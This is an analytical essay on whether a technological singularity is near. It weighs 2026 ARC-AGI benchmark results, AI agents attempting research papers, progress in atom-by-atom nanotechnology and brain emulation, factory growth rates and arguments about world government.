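The first version, ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids in which a rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help. Most AI approaches stayed below 20% for five years, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). Then OpenAI's o3, an early example of a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 87.5%. Chollet called this a breakthrough, while *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raised the possibility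 that the test was a poor measure of intelligence.

The foundation released a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. The winning competition entry that year scored 24%. By mid-2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 90% on both versions, as the newsletter writer Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

Some of that rise probably came from practice. A developer can generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on them, which defeats the purpose of the test. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning matched each number in a puzzle to its correct colour, although the prompt contained only the numbers. This suggests its training data included a lot of ARC-AGI material.

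ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a set of small video games without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has a few keys and a mouse click to work with. Only by trying things can the player find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score for each level is

min(1.15, h/a)²,

where h is the number of moves that a typical successful human needed and a is the number that the AI needed. A system that takes twice as many moves as the human gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, and the final score is the average over all the games.

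The squaring makes the scores easy to misread. A system that finished every level with about 3.6 times the human number of moves would score 7.8%. Sol's score of 7.8% therefore doesn't show, as Alberto assumes it does, that Sol solved fewer than one game in ten. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games also needs careful reading. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered the game for inclusion if at least two of them finished it.

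Even so, scores rose very fast. The figures below come from the foundation, Alberto and Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).

| Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at launch | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

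When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, its president, Greg Brockman, said people might one day look back on this model as the point when AGI was created, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Supporters of that claim could cite a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, well above the 62.7% in the table. Both figures are genuine, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that they come from two different set-ups.

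In the Standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. In the Provider Adapter set-up, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from earlier moves, and software condenses the record when it gets too long. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, even though only Sol's figure came from the Standard set-up. With both models in that set-up, the rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%. TNW also considered it significant that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points higher than it scored at maximum effort in the Standard set-up.

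TNW's headline about the harness (the software around a model) still goes too far. OpenAI had reported in July that the same two features tripled its scores. Tripling Sol's 7.8% would give only about 23%, so the model probably accounts for most of the rise to 99.9%. The foundation originally objected to special harnesses because they fail to carry over between games. One hand-built harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another. But the two features OpenAI reported on are not specific to particular games. Remembering one's own reasoning from move to move is useful in any game, and the people who set the human baseline were free to do it. The 62.7% score is better for comparing companies, but the 99.9% is a fairer guide to what Astra can do.

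With the adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected efficiency in moves to keep separating people from machines. For games of this kind, Chollet's complaint about slow learning no longer holds, at least if moves are the right measure. The foundation calls this choice "opinionated", since it leaves out the time and compute used to think between moves. The Standard run cost about $26,000, or roughly $475 a game if it covered the 55 games in the set once, while a human attempt cost about $13. The result would also mean less if OpenAI had trained Astra on many similar games, and ARC Prize does not say whether it did.

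ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. It said at launch that a top score would not prove AGI, because the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and a clear way to win, while a lot of real work is open-ended. It is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement. Someone who thinks AGI has arrived could fairly complain that the standard changes whenever a machine meets it. The foundation accepts this, since it builds each new test to measure whatever gap remains.

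According to Pixel Magazine, Chollet said after Astra that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted, and he brought forward his date for AGI. His older criticism may survive in a narrower form. In the abstract for *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025), he wrote that large-scale pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, had "plateaued on true generalization". In March 2026, models that had only been pretrained still did poorly even on ARC-AGI-1. The gains came from teaching models to reason, which Chollet's critics and supporters can both cite in their favour.

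### Scoring general intelligence by its parts

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Psychologists have spent a century working out which abilities intelligence tests measure, and the paper adapts their list to machines. The adapted list has ten components, each worth 10 points, and a total of 100 would mean AGI.

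| Component | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues left movement and touch off the list because they wanted to measure only mental abilities. The row for storing long-term memories quantifies the problem Bostrom complains about.

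The total depends heavily on the weights. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90% on speed and nothing on memory storage. It would earn nine points for speed, but he doubts that it could count as generally intelligent if it retained nothing between sessions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the psychological theory arose independently of AI, but whoever applies it to machines chooses the tests and weights.

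The total is also a poor guide to when AGI will arrive, because this definition is met only when the last component is, and memory storage did not improve at all while the total rose by 30 points in about two and a half years. At that rate the total would reach 100 in early 2029, but the overall trend can't be used to predict when memory storage will improve. GPT-5 is also more than a year old, and much of the evidence in the ARC-AGI table concerns later systems.

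### Whether general intelligence is already here

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, AI researchers at Google and Stanford, argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived. They compared the language models of the time to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was primitive but already general-purpose. On this view, a single system is generally intelligent if it can attempt almost any intellectual task described to it in plain words, even if it does many of them badly. The consultancy Forrester takes a similar view of Astra, as the title of *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* suggests.

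The argument is stronger than it was in 2023 because Astra can also work out tasks that nobody has described. Forrester also objects, fairly, that several of the ten tasks Marcus relies on look more like superintelligence than AGI. Few well-educated adults could write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, yet nobody denies that they have general intelligence. *A Definition of AGI*, which Marcus himself co-wrote, sets the standard for AGI at the level of a well-educated adult.

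Even the missing memory does not prove that present systems lack general intelligence. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form new long-term memories of events, but his IQ remained normal. It would be odd to say that he had lost his general intelligence, although he could not have run a research project.

The best argument on the other side appears in the ARC-AGI-3 paper. Reasoning models can automate work in a field, the foundation says, when two conditions hold:

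- the underlying model already has enough knowledge of the field;
- there is an exact way to check whether an answer is right.

Programming and much of mathematics meet both conditions. Human reasoning depends much less on knowing the field beforehand. The models remain "bottlenecked by human intelligence" because people have to gather the knowledge and build the checks before a machine can take over. If general intelligence means coping with whatever comes up, a system that needs this much preparation doesn't have it.

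Astra has weakened the first half of this argument by winning games it knew nothing about. The second half still stands, because every game has an exact check, which is whether the player finishes the level. Whether Astra counts as generally intelligent is largely a matter of how strictly one defines the term, but the date of an intelligence explosion depends on how well such systems do research when no exact check exists.

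### Which gaps would hold up AI research

A machine can lack a lot that people have and still be useful in AI research. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had "autonomously post-trained" a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which means it carried out the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour. Alberto finds it baffling that a model can do this and still score 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Kirgis and colleagues describe the achievement more modestly, as help that saved researchers several weeks, and note that OpenAI's 81-page technical report on the model does not mention it. Even if they are right, a system can speed up AI research while failing at games that untrained people can solve.

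Several of the missing abilities would hardly matter. Laboratories judge a training method by whether it works, so an AI that invents one need not be conscious. It doesn't need a body either, because work on training methods takes place on computers. Physical skill and a grasp of the physical world would matter more if progress came to depend on new chip factories. But by then, AI systems doing research might have helped to develop both abilities, which would make them results of an intelligence explosion rather than causes.

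Learning on the job matters more, because a research project can last for months. But an AI company can keep the lessons outside the model, in notes, code and training data for the next model. At Anthropic's current pace of training new models, a lesson could in principle reach one within months. Efficient learning also matters, because it would ease the compute bottleneck.

The most serious gap is in reasoning, especially in judging which questions are worth pursuing and when an approach has failed. Walsh's doubt about speed applies here, because a faster machine with poor judgement only makes the same mistakes sooner.

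### Two rejected papers

Kirgis and colleagues tested that judgement directly. They used the central research questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when new data no longer resembles the old, for models that make predictions from tables.

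Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, rented chips for experiments and web access. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers as they would any conference submission and rejected both. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper scored 2 and the tables paper scored 1. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the tables paper, objected that the agent had committed "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy" by trying a few signals, finding that they failed and concluding that no such signal could work.

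The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to step in for only one software bug. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled the original authors' early ideas.

Problems began when those hypotheses failed. The agent working on the personas question had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent discarded six approaches in its first fourteen hours and didn't seriously change course in the remaining 110 or so. Both agents could consult AI reviewers, which identified many of the faults that the human reviewers found later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They stopped with more than half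 of their model budget unused, although neither paper had met its agent's standard for success.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, and saw most of the same failures. Sol mismanaged its budget differently, spending the full $3,000 in just over two days.

This is some of the best evidence that present systems lack an ability that research requires, but it comes from only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the project's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Most human submissions to NeurIPS are rejected too, though scores of 1 and 2 are not close to acceptance. The tests also did not include Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, which did much better than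 Opus 4.8 and Sol on ARC-AGI-3.

Kirgis and colleagues themselves raise the more basic doubt that AI progress may not depend on open-ended research of this kind. Much of the work at an AI company consists of improving a number, such as the time needed to train a model to a given standard. Agents have already beaten human experts at some of these tasks, including speeding up the training of small language models. If such work is enough, the loop could run without the judgement that the agents lacked. Otherwise, people will have to keep supplying it, which is the capability limit in Tadepalli's model.

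The gap in judgement might also close quickly. If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts to train better AI researchers. The AI reviewers that the agents consulted were right to be critical, but both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

So the far-off argument's first condition is too broad to set a date. Someone could be certain that machines will never be conscious and still expect an intelligence explosion within a few years. Anyone who argues for a late date from what machines lack today would have to show that research judgement is necessary and that it will take a long time to develop. The two rejected papers give some evidence that it is necessary, but almost none that it will take a long time. The rise on ARC-AGI-3 from 0.5% to 62.7% in about six months suggests that a missing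 ability may not stay missing for long, though open-ended research may prove much harder than games. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test on more papers with newer models. If the original authors began to accept the results, that would be better evidence for an early date than any score on a game.

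## Whether technology that looks like magic must come first

The second condition in the far-off argument comes from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, whose third law is that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. The roboticist Brooks (2017) illustrates it by imagining that someone hands Isaac Newton an iPhone. Newton had worked out where colours come from, but he knew nothing of electricity, so he couldn't have explained how the phone shows a film. He couldn't have guessed its limits either, and might have expected it to run forever without charging or to turn lead into gold.

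Brooks concludes that nobody can refute a claim about magic-like technology, because nobody knows what the technology would be unable to do. He was criticising people who credit future AI with unlimited powers, but his point also counts against people who say technology that looks like magic must come before the singularity. Their condition can't set a date, because whether something looks like magic depends on who is looking. The world met the condition years ago by Newton's standards, but may never meet it by the standards of people who grow up with a technology, since they know roughly what it does and how it breaks.

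The condition becomes testable if particular technologies take the place of "magic". Four of them come up often in writing about the singularity:

- molecular nanotechnology, in which machines build things by placing atoms one at a time;
- nanorobots that travel through the brain and link it to computers;
- whole-brain emulation, which means running a detailed model of a particular brain on a computer;
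- factories that copy themselves.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil expected nanorobots to scan brains from the inside during the 2020s and mind uploading to be possible by 2040. He expects nanorobots to connect brains to computers in the 2030s.

### Placing atoms one by one

The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed molecular nanotechnology in the 1980s. He imagined an assembler, a machine too small to see that would build objects by bringing molecules together in exactly the right positions. Cells already contain something similar, the ribosome, which builds proteins piece by piece.

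Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel prize in chemistry, argued in 2001 that such machines were impossible. He wrote that each atom in a chemical reaction is sensitive to all its neighbours, so an assembler would need many tiny arms to control them all. Because the arms would also be made of atoms, they would not fit into the space (the "fat fingers" problem). They would also stick to the atoms they were moving (the "sticky fingers" problem). Drexler and several colleagues replied that many reactions involve only two partners, so one can stay fixed while a single arm carries the other. They said that some atoms would stick, but not in every reaction, and that the ribosome works without either problem.

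By 2003 Smalley had accepted that something like a ribosome could do precise chemistry. But he said that ribosomes work in water, and that biology cannot make steel or a crystal of silicon. Drexler answered that well-chosen reactions would be as reliable as switching in a computer. Smalley replied that simply pushing molecules together would usually give the wrong product. The exchange ended there, and neither man had an experiment that could settle the disagreement.

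Researchers have now done some of the missing experiments. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), from the Ottawa company CBN Nano Technologies, attached pairs of carbon atoms to chosen spots on silicon. They scattered upright molecules over a surface, each with a carbon pair at its tip, and held a flat silicon chip above them. A layer of hydrogen protected the chip, so they removed two hydrogen atoms where the carbon should go. Then they lowered the chip towards one of the molecules, 50 trillionths of a metre further on each attempt, until the carbon bonded to the silicon. When they pulled the chip away, the carbon pair separated from the molecule and stayed on the silicon.

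This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. The largest pattern is an X made of nine pairs (18 carbon atoms). Cowie and colleagues also added second pairs to the first, which produced four-atom chains that no one had reported before.

Smalley was wrong about this reaction, at least, because one "finger" was enough and it let go. But a companion paper from the same company, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), partly supports him. The team used the same molecule on silicon without the protective hydrogen, and it left its carbon behind only 54% of the time, often pulling out a silicon atom instead. The results were so unpredictable that the team could aim for a particular arrangement over only about five steps. They then redesigned the molecule, mainly by replacing one germanium atom with carbon, and the new version removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts.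 So pushing molecules together is not enough, as Smalley said, but careful design can make a reaction dependable, as Drexler said.

Both papers are preprints, and Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who signed the 2001 reply to Smalley, co-wrote each one. The results would be more convincing if another laboratory replicated them.

An assembler is still very far away. At a 93% success rate per step, a hundred steps in a row would all succeed about once in a thousand tries, and a practical product might need several hundred million atoms. Even 163 successes without a failure can't rule out an error rate of 1%, which would mean a million mistakes in a hundred million steps. Blue and colleagues did remove a stray silicon atom, a first form of error correction. The work is also much slower than the million or so operations a second that Drexler proposed, because the Ottawa researchers stop to take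 a new image after each small approach. They also work at temperatures close to absolute zero.

These results don't imply a date. In 1989, researchers at IBM spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms, more atoms than the carbon X contains. But they only had to drag the atoms into place, which is much easier than bonding them, so the two atom counts don't form a trend.

Nanorobots for the brain would need all this and more. The neuroscientist David Linden doubts that they could move through the brain, because the spaces between its cells are too small. No such robot exists, and Kurzweil's date for scanning brains from the inside is only about three years away.

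### Copying a brain

Whole-brain emulation is further along, partly because researchers can do it in pieces. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation with the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style very well, but it would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out. An emulation would recall the memory or report that it was missing, because it reproduces the processes inside the brain as well as their output.

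The work has four steps:

1. **Scan.** Researchers record the activity of neurons while the animal is alive. After its death they preserve the brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope.
2. **Reconstruct.** Software lines up the images and traces every neuron and its connections. People then correct the mistakes.
3. **Model.** Researchers choose equations for the neurons and connections, and adjust them to fit the recordings.
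4. **Run.** A computer runs the model, ideally connected to a real or simulated body, and researchers compare its behaviour with the animal's.

The table shows how far the mapping has got. The neuron counts are approximate, except for the worm's.

| Brain | Neurons | Wiring map |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Complete |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Scanned, with corrections under way |
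| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete, for several flies |
| Mouse | 70 million | None of a whole brain |
| Human | 86 billion | None of a whole brain |

A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the largest brain that has been completely mapped. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping cost about $16,500 per neuron for the original worm map, published in 1986, and about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and probably more, since mammals have larger and more complicated neurons. For the map to cost a billion dollars, the cost per neuron would have to fall by another factor of 8,600. It has fallen 165-fold in about forty years. At that average rate, the further fall would take about seventy years, so a billion-dollar map of one human brain would be possible in the 2090s.

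This estimate is rough, and the pace could easily change. Zanichelli and colleagues think that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so a large project could make a big difference. They also credit much of the fall in cost to AI that traces neurons, which people used to do slowly. Better AI should therefore bring the date forward.

A wiring map alone is not enough to emulate a brain, though. Brooks pointed out in 2017 that scientists had known the worm's wiring for about thirty years, yet a team trying to simulate all 302 neurons had reported that it was not even halfway there. By 2025, models based on the map could reproduce some of the worm's behaviours. The map doesn't show how strong each connection is or which chemicals act on it, and recordings that could supply these details are scarce. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has yet recorded every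 signal from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once.

Nobody knows how much detail a brain emulation needs, either. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam asks whether an emulated brain could respond to an antidepressant. Many drugs work by attaching to receptors on neurons, and large brain simulations usually leave the receptors out. An emulation might not need them, just as a bridge simulation doesn't need to model molecules. Naam thinks uploading is possible but expects the first uploads to be flawed.

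Computing power looks like the smaller obstacle. Naam described an IBM simulation of 1.6 billion simplified neurons that ran about 600 times slower than real time, and he expected a supercomputer to simulate a human-sized network in real time by 2035 to 2040. Researchers have since run simulations close to that size, again with simplified neurons, but these don't reproduce the wiring of any actual person's brain.

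### Arguments from difficulty

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made the best-known general case that such technologies are remote. In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), a response to Kurzweil's book, he gave five reasons for not spending his life on the singularity. Two of them provide little evidence about when it might happen. One is that other people were already working on it. The other is the Doomsday Argument, a disputed probabilistic argument that humanity may not have long left, which is a reason to doubt that a singularity will ever happen.

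Aaronson's main reason is close to the far-off argument itself. Researchers in his field constantly face problems that they can state perfectly but have no idea how to solve, so they learn to look for an easier question that must be answered first. He saw many such unanswered questions between the science of 2008 and human-level AI. He also thought that a distant goal might turn out to be the wrong one for reasons no one could yet foresee. His last reason was that he had worked in AI. He said he would guess only if forced, and his guess was that human-level AI would take "many more centuries or millennia".

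Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, replied in the comments that Aaronson was treating his own ignorance of how to build AI as knowledge that it was far away. He wrote that flight still looked fifty years off or impossible when it was five years off. This is a good reply to the guess that AI will take centuries, but it doesn't support an early date. Someone who doesn't know how to solve a problem should spread the probability over a wide range of dates, including near ones.

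One of Aaronson's own examples shows how a question that seems to be a prerequisite can turn out not to need an answer first. At twelve, he tried to write a program that could hold a conversation, and got stuck on the part that was supposed to understand the user's question. Language models now answer such questions easily. Their developers built them without first finding out what understanding is, though that might well have seemed necessary.

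Aaronson also doubts that superhuman technology would be magic in any deep sense. Above a fairly low threshold, any computer can do whatever any other computer can, given enough time and memory. If minds are similar, people could follow what a superintelligence was doing, only much more slowly. That may be true, but it would not be much help to people trying to keep control. If a human needed ten thousand years to follow one year of machine thought, people could not predict it in practice.

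Naam makes a more specific argument from chemistry. Scientists began using computers to predict how molecules behave in the 1950s. A dollar now buys trillions of times as much computing power as it did then, yet the problem is still hard because the computation required grows much faster than the size of the molecule. Exact calculations are infeasible beyond a few electrons. The fastest approximate methods scale as N², where N is the number of atoms, so a trillion times as much computing power can handle a million times as many atoms, but these methods are also the least accurate. One standard accurate method scales as N⁷, so the same increase in computing power allows a molecule only about fifty times as large.

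Naam then supposes that designing intelligence is an N² problem. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor √2 times as intelligent as itself, a gain of about 40%. The successor is ahead of its designer by a smaller factor, so it manages only a 19% gain, and the next gain is about 9%. The gains multiply to

2^(1/2) × 2^(1/4) × 2^(1/8) × … = 2.

The AI doubles its intelligence once and then stops.

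The calculation is correct, but it makes the odd assumption that each gain depends only on how far a designer surpasses the previous one. A second team exactly as clever as the first would therefore improve nothing, however long it worked. Real engineers would make some improvements. Naam's next example is Intel, which used its own chips to design better chips, and whose doubling times stayed roughly constant for decades. He is right that this was not an explosion, but it was steady exponential growth, which his formula rules out.

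The chemistry example is also dated. Naam's list of hard problems included protein folding, which means predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved this problem for single proteins by learning from shapes that scientists had already measured, rather than by calculating the physics of every atom. How fast the work grows under one method is poor evidence of how fast it must grow under a better one, and an AI researcher's job would be to find better methods. But AlphaFold could not have learned without those measurements, which laboratories had spent decades making one at a time.

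### What an intelligence explosion would have to wait for

The earlier test of whether something is a cause, part or result of the singularity also applies to the four technologies. Many people, including Vinge, expect such technologies to be results. If nanotechnology is a result of the singularity, requiring it to come first is circular.

Kurzweil counts some of these technologies as parts of the merger he calls the singularity. By that definition, the evidence on nanorobots and brain emulation is a good reason to think 2045 is too early. If the merger has to wait for an affordable map of a human brain, the estimate above puts it in the 2090s or later. But the definition of the singularity doesn't affect the speed of AI research.

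Whole-brain emulation could still be a cause of the singularity, since a fast copy of a good researcher's brain would be one way to get a machine that does research. But it isn't a prerequisite, because AI systems already do some research without copying anyone's brain, and the singularity's timing depends on the quickest route. Molecular nanotechnology would be a prerequisite only if progress in software stalled without it.

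Software can arguably keep improving without such technology because AI research happens on computers. A better training method requires no new material or machine, and a company can use it as soon as its next model is ready. METR found that progress at Anthropic, which uses ordinary chips, has roughly doubled in speed. Whether this speed-up can lead to further speed-ups depends on the conditions for a software-only explosion, none of which involves nanotechnology.

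The opposing case is that knowledge of the physical world comes from experiments and construction, which take time however clever the experimenter is. AlphaFold, for example, relied on decades of laboratory work. Naam similarly argues that the hardware for every AI system depends on tens of thousands of people who worked on chip-making, optics and metals, and that the first machine smarter than a human would not come close to matching all of them together.

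This case is strong for medicine, materials and nanotechnology itself, but weaker for AI, where most experiments are training runs. Training runs need chips, and the compute bottleneck may turn out to be real. Still, a company that runs short can buy more of the chips that factories already make, without waiting for technology that looks like magic, though building more factories is slow.

### How fast factories could multiply

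If construction sets the pace, much depends on how quickly machines could build more machines. In an extreme case Smalley worked out in 2001, a single assembler placing a billion atoms a second would need about 19 million years to make twelve grams of diamond. But if assemblers could copy themselves, one would become a billion billion in about a minute, and together they could make the diamond in less than a thousandth of a second. Drexler and his colleagues objected that a million atoms a second was more realistic, since the faster machines would overheat and fall apart. At that speed, an assembler made of a billion atoms would copy itself in about 17 minutes, and the sixty doublings needed to reach a billion billion would take 17 hours.

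No one can build the first of these assemblers, so their speed says nothing about the years before it exists. Robots and ordinary factories are a more practical case. Suppose that machines do all the work, including mining and repairs. Let c be the number of years the whole system needs to produce goods worth as much as itself, and s the share of its output that goes into expanding it. The system then grows at a rate of s/c a year, and

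doubling time = 0.69 × c/s.

The values below are illustrative, but dividing the capital of present-day economies by their yearly output would give a c of roughly three.

| Years to produce its own value (c) | Share reinvested (s) | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | half | 4.2 years | 14 years |
| 3 | all | 2.1 years | 7 years |
| 1 | all | 8 months | 2.3 years |

These figures leave out wear, shortages of materials and the time it takes to plan and build, so real growth would be slower. Growth in the first row is still much faster than that of any large economy today. It requires robots that can do nearly every physical job, but no technology that looks like magic. Machines that could design and control such robots would be a large step in AI, so these factories are more likely to follow an intelligence explosion than to precede one. They would then affect how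 long after the explosion the wider singularity arrives, which on these figures is between a few years and a few decades.

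## Whether humanity must first be politically united

The far-off argument's third condition is political. A singularity supposedly has to wait until humanity forms a single political community, and a world of about two hundred quarrelling states is nowhere near that. "United" can mean anything from a lasting peace to a world government, and people who think unity must come first may have any of four reasons in mind:

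- no single country can gather enough money, talent and materials;
- war or rivalry between states would stop the work;
- a singularity transforms a whole civilisation, so there must be one civilisation for it to transform;
- humanity ought to unite first, because a singularity in a divided world would be too dangerous.

The last reason is about what people should do, so it could be a good one even if a singularity arrived next year. Only the other reasons, which are about what can happen, could show that the date is far off.

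### The thinking planet

Nobody seems to have published a developed defence of the strict claim that a singularity is impossible until humanity unites politically. The closest ideas are older theories of the noosphere, a planet-wide sphere of thought. According to organism.earth, Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, Édouard Le Roy and Vladimir Vernadsky developed the idea in the early twentieth century. Vernadsky, a Russian geochemist, thought that humanity as a whole had become a geological force and would reshape the living world through reason.

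Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest who studied fossils, gave machines a larger role. In *The Formation of the Noosphere*, he described all the machines on earth as growing into one network, since each new machine depends on many others. He thought radio and television already linked people's minds and early computers were speeding up their thinking. Machines also freed people from manual work, and he expected research to become humanity's main occupation. He saw only two great political blocs left in the world and thought they would inevitably merge. He wrote that no one had ever seen what a united humanity could do, and he wondered what would happen "when the circuit is suddenly completed".

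This supplies a real argument for the strict claim. Suppose the intelligence behind a singularity belongs to the whole network of people and machines rather than to any one laboratory. Borders, secrecy and war divide that network. Companies hide their training methods and governments restrict chip sales, so rivals waste years rediscovering what someone else already knows. If the network must reach a certain strength before runaway progress can begin, a divided humanity might never reach it.

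The weak point in Teilhard's argument is its threshold. Secrecy only slows progress, and he gave no reason to think that the network would have no dramatic effect until the last link was in place. The computers he admired have since led to the internet and large language models, while the world has remained divided.

Teilhard also supports this argument less than he seems to. In *Teilhard de Chardin and Transhumanism*, the philosopher Steinhart (2008) quotes a passage in which Teilhard makes "collective maturity" a necessary condition for the return of Christ, which Teilhard understood as a transformation of humanity at the end of its evolution. Steinhart calls this event Teilhard's singularity, but the merger of people with machines, which is much closer to Kurzweil's singularity, comes earlier in Teilhard's scheme. Teilhard thought the final stage might take several million years, so anyone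 who adopts his condition should probably accept his timescale too.

A looser version of the idea is that humanity must first become a "planetary civilisation". Chu (2014), in *What Is the Singularity?*, doubts that Vinge's singularity is even remotely close, and expects humanity to reach what astronomers call Type I status in 100 to 200 years. But Type I means mastery of the energy available on Earth, so two hundred rival states could reach it collectively without uniting, and a world government could still fall far short if it were poor.

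### When a world state might arrive

The date that the strict claim implies depends on when humanity might unite. The best-known guess comes from the political scientist Alexander Wendt. Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State is Inevitable*, defines a world state as one that holds a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. He expects the world to get there in five stages:

1. a system of states that recognise no common rules;
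2. a society of states that accept each other's right to exist;
3. a world society, in which individuals have recognition too;
4. collective security, in which states defend one another;
5. a world state.

Two forces drive the process. States compete by inventing deadlier weapons, which makes war between equals increasingly ruinous. People and groups also fight for recognition of who they are, and Wendt thinks only a world state can securely give everyone that recognition. In an interview with Science 2.0, he called the struggle for recognition the main driver and technology a secondary one.

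He guessed 100 to 200 years, with a question mark after the 200, and added that nothing in his argument depended on it. That puts the world state between 2103 and 2203. Wendt (2015), in *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary*, gave the same 100 or 200 years, which moves the range to 2115 to 2215. On the strict claim, then, a singularity is at least about eighty years away and perhaps nearly two centuries.

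The evidence for this guess is weak. Wendt's most striking evidence is an estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political units five thousand years ago, compared with fewer than 200 today. At that average rate, the number halves about every 430 years, so going from 200 to one would take another 3,300 years. The number has also risen since the Second World War, as Wendt acknowledges. He also pointed to the growing unity of Europe and to great powers' habit of asking the United Nations to approve their wars. Since then, Britain has left the European Union, and Russia has invaded Ukraine and vetoed the Security Council resolution condemning the invasion.

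Other scholars doubt that a world state is inevitable. In a debate with Wendt, *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* (Shannon and Wendt, 2005), Vaughn Shannon objected that Wendt leaves too little room for people to choose otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* describes Wendt as something of an outlier in a field where almost nobody supports a coercive world government. However, *The Time of Perils* (2025) argues from several theories of international relations that humanity will probably come under one system of governance if it doesn't die out first.

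Earlier predictions are a reason for caution. *Is World Government Inevitable?* quotes one that the philosopher Bertrand Russell made in 1950 and that did not come true. He wrote that, barring something quite unforeseeable, by the end of the century humanity would have died out, fallen back into barbarism or united under a single government.

Wendt's world state would also do little beyond deciding when anyone may use force. Countries could keep their own taxes, schools and even armies. It would bring peace without pooling money for research, so it would satisfy someone who worries that war will stop the research, but not someone who thinks the research needs all of humanity's resources.

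### Whether one country can afford it

In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. That is $125 billion a year, or roughly 0.1% of world output, so spending on this scale doesn't require a united humanity.

The cost could keep rising until one country can't pay, but unity would help less than one might expect. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so a united humanity making the same effort could spend about four times as much. Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the leading models had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that pace, a fourfold increase takes

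ln 4 / ln 2.4 ≈ 1.6 years.

America alone would therefore reach any budget it could afford about nineteen months later than a united world would. If spending grew by only 10% a year, the delay would be about fifteen years. Political unity would be a prerequisite only if a singularity cost more than the richest country could ever pay, and nobody has shown that it would.

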